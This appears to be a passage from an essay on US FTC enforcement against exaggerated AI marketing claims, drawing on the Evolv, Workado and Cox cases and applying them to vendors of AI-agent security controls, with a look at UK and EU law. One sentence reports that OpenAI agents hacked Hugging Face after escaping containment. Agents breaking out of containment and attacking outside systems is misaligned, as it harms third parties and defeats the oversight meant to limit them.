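In February 2023 a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division published advice on AI marketing. Atleson (2023), in *Keep your AI claims in check*, told companies that the FTC might ask four questions about their advertisements:

- Does the seller exaggerate what the product can do? A performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it is true only for certain users or under certain conditions.
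- Does the seller promise that the product does something better than one without AI? That comparison needs proof too, and a seller that can't get proof shouldn't make it.
- Does the seller know the foreseeable risks? It can't just blame another company that developed the technology, or plead that the technology is a black box.
- Does the product use AI at all? Using an AI tool to develop a product doesn't make the product AI-powered.

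All four questions apply easily to agents. Meta's filter did far better in Meta's own test than in Liu's, so an advertisement quoting only Meta's figure would be true only under certain conditions. The slogan that only agents can secure agents is a comparison that needs proof. Many companies sell agents built on another developer's model, and under the third question they would still be responsible for the agents' failures. The fourth would cover some of what Gartner calls "agent washing".

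The FTC has almost certainly removed Atleson's post from its website. In March 2025 the agency removed more than 300 posts. LeadingAge Ohio's *FTC Removes Posts Critical of Amazon, Microsoft, and AI Companies* (2025) reported that the business guidance page no longer had anything from President Biden's term. Atleson's post dates from that term and appeared on the business blog, according to Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* (2023), though the news reports don't mention it. The FTC removed at least three more posts about AI that August and September, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*.

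The removal made the advice harder to find but didn't change the law. Staff guidance describes how the agency's lawyers read the law, and it binds nobody. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) explains that even a policy statement from the commissioners is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The Act itself, formal regulations and court decisions do bind sellers. An order settling a case binds only the company concerned and people acting with it, but other companies study these orders for signs of what the FTC will pursue.

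### Evolv and the seven-inch knife

The case closest to a claim about agent controls involves Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through weapons scanners that use AI. By 2024, more than 800 American schools had them. In November 2024, the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. Evolv had also claimed that the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. Atleson was one of the two lead lawyers on the case.

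According to the FTC, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and somebody used it to stab a student. School officials then made the scanner more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of the people walking through, a school with 1,000 students would have to check 500 of them every morning, which schools had bought the scanners partly to avoid.

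An Evolv scanner could catch more weapons at one setting and ignore more laptops at another, but the advertisements promised both at once. Filters for agents involve the same trade-off, so a vendor that advertised its detection rate at a strict setting and its false-alarm rate at a lenient one would be making much the same kind of claim. Evolv also took a risk by using the word "all", because a single missed knife would make the claim false.

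The FTC's second charge was about Evolv's promotion of a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped to design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

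Evolv published a 25-page version of the report. A 52-page version came out by mistake after a public records request, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. In the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and it detected only 58% of knives.

This second charge would stand even if the scanner worked perfectly, because Evolv's description of the test was itself a product claim. A control vendor that advertises an independent test should therefore be ready to say who designed it, who paid for it and who edited the report.

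Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) allows the company to make claims about its products' performance only if they aren't misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. The order also required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners after more than 45 days of use.

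These exclusions are presumably based on the assumption that an experienced customer knew what it was getting. That is reasonable for false alarms, which a school would notice within days, but much less so for missed weapons, because a month may pass without anybody bringing a knife. A month-long trial of an agent may likewise pass without an attack.

The settlement cost Evolv fairly little. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reported the company's statement that it would pay nothing and that the right to cancel covered about 237 of its 5,323 scanners, or 4%. Evolv also said the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the fundamental effectiveness of its technology.

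The terms were this mild mainly because of a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The Court held that the section of the Act the FTC had most often used to recover money allows only injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop. The commissioners disagreed about whether even the right to cancel went too far. Ferguson argued that the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won through misrepresentation. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, replied that the order rewrote the contracts and amounted to a refund.

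Exaggeration remains profitable when remedies are weak. Suppose a vendor earns $2 million by advertising a false detection rate before the FTC acts. If the vendor only has to stop making the claim, it keeps the $2 million, less its lawyers' fees. The FTC can get refunds through a separate process, but if the company fights, this takes two cases, first before the agency and then in federal court.

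### When the customer is a business

The Evolv case involved schools rather than individual consumers, and the FTC has since brought several cases on behalf of small companies. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases about exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses.

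Workado sold software for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, which the FTC compared to a coin toss. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic text, while Workado had told customers it was also developed using blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) describes Workado as pitching the tool to marketers, who could use it to make AI-written copy look human.

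The Workado case is a warning to anyone quoting a single detection rate. A detector could score very well on academic abstracts and still be useless on blog posts, just as PIGuard did well on one set of prompt injections and badly on another. Workado was answerable for the figure it advertised even though, as CyberScoop reported, it hadn't built or trained the model, which came from the public site Hugging Face.

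Workado paid no penalty. The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, requires the company to have evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, to keep that evidence and to notify customers. A company that breaks such an order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation.

Air AI came closer to selling an agent. It advertised "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff, along with business coaching and licences to resell its services. The FTC alleged in August 2025 that customers, many of them small-business owners, had lost as much as $250,000 each. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to take $50,000 because Air AI and its owners couldn't pay the full amount.

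The Air AI complaint was mostly about promised earnings and refunds, so it is weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a claim that an agent is safe. The case does show that customers may recover little from a large judgment. If 100 of them had each lost $250,000, the $50,000 would give them $500 each.

In May 2026 the FTC announced a case against CMG Media Corporation, known as Cox Media Group, and two smaller marketing firms. They had sold small businesses a service called "Active Listening". The firms said it used AI to pick out relevant conversations from people's phones and other devices and target ads at those people, who had agreed to this. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone, and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each.

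The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, because they had supplied it with misleading marketing material. Vendors often sell agent controls through resellers, so a vendor that gives its resellers a brochure with a false detection rate may be liable for the brochure as well as for its own website.

Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) advises that sellers need the same substantiation for claims made to businesses as for claims made to consumers. But most of the customers in these cases were schools and small firms. A large bank that negotiated its own contract and tested the product for six months would have more trouble showing that a slogan had misled it.

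### What the FTC pursues now

The Trump administration has continued to pursue cases about false capability claims but has dropped a broader theory of liability. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr gave users the means to publish fake ones. In December 2025 it reopened the matter and set the settlement order aside. According to DiResta's summary in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), it did so because the complaint didn't allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing, that the product was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr had reason to know its users would break the law.

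Rytr and the small firms in the Cox case both faced a "means and instrumentalities" charge, but Rytr sold a general tool that somebody might misuse, while the small firms supplied the misleading text. Under this approach, the FTC is unlikely to pursue an agent developer merely because criminals could misuse its agent. It could still act if the developer falsely advertised that criminals couldn't misuse it.

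In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The agency argues that customers expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, so a company may deceive them by secretly steering the answers towards another goal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) says the proposal followed a presidential order about state AI laws. It names Colorado's law against discriminatory outcomes as one that might lead developers to alter their systems' output.

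Most of this has little to do with agent safety, but two points could apply to it. A company may be deceiving its customers if it misstates how likely incorrect outputs are, even though an incorrect output is not deceptive in itself. And a disclosure counts only if it is prominent enough to change what customers expect. A developer that advertises an accounts agent as reliable couldn't make that claim acceptable by disclosing on page 40 of its terms of service that the agent makes errors.

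The proposal met strong opposition. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argued in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC took comments until 31 July. The statement was still a proposal when DiResta wrote about it in mid-August, and it is unclear whether the FTC has adopted it since. Adoption wouldn't create a new law, but developers would know which cases to expect.

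The FTC has also begun to look at agents directly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face after the company failed to contain them properly. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

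Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, said in September that companies are responsible for what their agents do. Zweifel-Keegan adds in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency can enforce the safety commitments developers made at the White House that month. The commitments are voluntary, but a company that makes a public promise and breaks it may have deceived its customers. A developer that advertised its outside auditor and then ignored the audit might therefore face a case about the advertisement, even though no statute required the audit.

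### Why exaggerated threats rarely reach a court

Every FTC case described so far is about a product. The Evolv order lists the subjects on which the company needs evidence, including weapon detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results. The list doesn't include how often students bring weapons to school. If Evolv had exaggerated that figure tenfold, schools might have bought just as many scanners.

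The test for deception does not exclude threat claims, and the obstacles to applying it to them are mostly practical. In the earlier example, a vendor who exaggerated the yearly risk sold a company a control that cost more than it was worth. A false statement that causes such a purchase is clearly material.

Many threat claims are too vague to disprove. "Your attack surface grows" is true of almost any company that installs new software. Others are predictions, such as that agents will cause a major breach next year, and can't be disproved yet. A vendor can also accurately report that 88% of survey respondents said yes and leave readers to overlook the word "suspected". The FTC could still call the survey claim misleading, but it would have to prove how buyers understood it. A vendor may also publish its warning as research or commentary, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than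 advertising.

Threat claims also produce few complaints. Customers can tell something went wrong when a filter misses an attack, but those who bought a filter they didn't need see no incidents and may be satisfied. Competitors often report one another's false product claims, which take away their sales. They have little reason to object to a false threat claim, because it tends to increase sales for every control vendor.

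Exaggerated threats hurt agent developers, and the Lanham Act lets a developer sue when a vendor's advertising makes false claims about its product. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a federal appeals court held that when a security company labelled a competitor's programs "malicious" and a "threat", it was making factual claims that a court could test, not just giving opinions. CodeConductor's statement that Replit's agent had caused "total data loss" looks like a claim Replit could dispute under the Act, since the user recovered the data. If a vendor makes a claim about "AI agents" in general without naming a product, no single developer has an obvious case.

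### When a false alarm is illegal

The FTC has acted against false alarms about a particular customer's computer. In December 2008 it sued Innovative Marketing and several associates over "scareware", software that frightens people into paying for a fix. Their advertisements sent web users to a page that ran a fake scan of the visitor's computer. The scan always reported viruses, illegal pornography or dangerous errors, and the page then offered a program such as WinFixer or XP Antivirus, usually for $39.95 or more. According to the FTC, over a million people bought the software. A court later ordered one executive, Kristy Ross, to pay more than $163 million, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2014.

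The statement "your computer has a virus" was specific, and investigators could disprove it by running the fake scan on a clean machine. John McAfee's inflated estimate of Michelangelo infections also helped sell software, but it was about computers worldwide, and nobody could check it in advance.

Ordinary companies can cross this line too, and one case shows the credence goods problem in a very simple form. In 2019 Office Depot agreed to pay $25 million, and its supplier Support.com $10 million, over a free computer check in Office Depot's shops. The check began with four questions, such as whether the computer had become slow. According to the FTC, anyone who answered yes to even one was told the computer had malware symptoms, whatever the scan found, and staff then offered repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars.

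Many control vendors offer companies a free assessment of their agents. If an assessment reported "critical exposure" regardless of how a customer's agents were set up, it would resemble Office Depot's computer check. A vendor can reduce this risk by showing the customer which permission or connection caused the warning. It should also make sure a company with well-restricted agents can get a good result.

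Precise claims about whole groups of companies fall between the fake scan and the vague slogan. Gravitee's claim about healthcare organisations, for example, left out the word "suspected", which was in its survey question. A regulator would find this easier to challenge than a warning about growing attack surfaces, because anyone can compare the two wordings. Nobody seems to have brought such a case about agents, perhaps because each buyer's loss is small and hard to trace to one sentence.

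### Certifiers and self-regulation

A company that certifies others is also making claims. In 2014 TRUSTe, whose privacy seal Edelman had studied, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recheck certified companies every year but failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008.

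TRUSTe got into trouble for skipping checks it had promised, not for having lax standards. A certifier of agents runs the same risk if it promises quarterly tests and misses one. But if it openly describes an easy test and carries it out on time, customers have little basis for complaint under this law, even if most of them never read the description and take the badge as proof of safety.

American advertisers also regulate themselves through the National Advertising Division, part of BBB National Programs, which reviews advertisements and recommends changes, often after a competitor complains. Its recommendations have no legal force, but Fleischaker notes that regulators and lawyers can cite them. The division has objected to companies advertising AI features before release, to demonstrations that imply better performance than customers will get, and to productivity claims based on users'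 impressions. In 2025 it found that a survey of how productive people felt with Microsoft's Copilot didn't support an objective claim that Copilot made them more productive. By the same reasoning, a survey showing that customers feel safer wouldn't support a claim that an agent control prevents attacks.

This system can move faster than a lawsuit, and competitors are well placed to spot a misleading test. But it depends mostly on their complaints, so it is no better at catching threat claims that help them all.

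### Britain and the European Union

British and European law also treats consumers and business customers differently. Since April 2025, a British act has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. Regulations from 2008 cover companies that mislead other businesses, but they don't give the authority the same power to fine. In the European Union, one directive protects consumers and another covers misleading advertising to businesses. Under the second, a court can require the advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or too weak.

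Britain and the EU ban sellers from making materially inaccurate claims about the risk to a consumer's personal security, or their family's, if the consumer doesn't buy the product. The FTC Act has no close counterpart to this ban, which applies even without proof that the claim changed anyone's decision. A company that exaggerated burglary figures to sell home alarms could break it, but a vendor that exaggerated incidents involving AI agents to sell a filter to an accounts department would not, because the customer is a business and nobody's personal security is at stake.

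Britain's advertising code goes a little further, requiring advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them and forbidding them to cause fear without a justifiable reason. Under the code, a consumer is anyone likely to see an advertisement, including people at work, so the code could cover a frightening advertisement about agents. The Advertising Standards Authority applies the code but can't impose fines. It publishes its rulings and asks the advertiser to withdraw or change the advertisement, but a security chief may already have signed a three-year contract by then.
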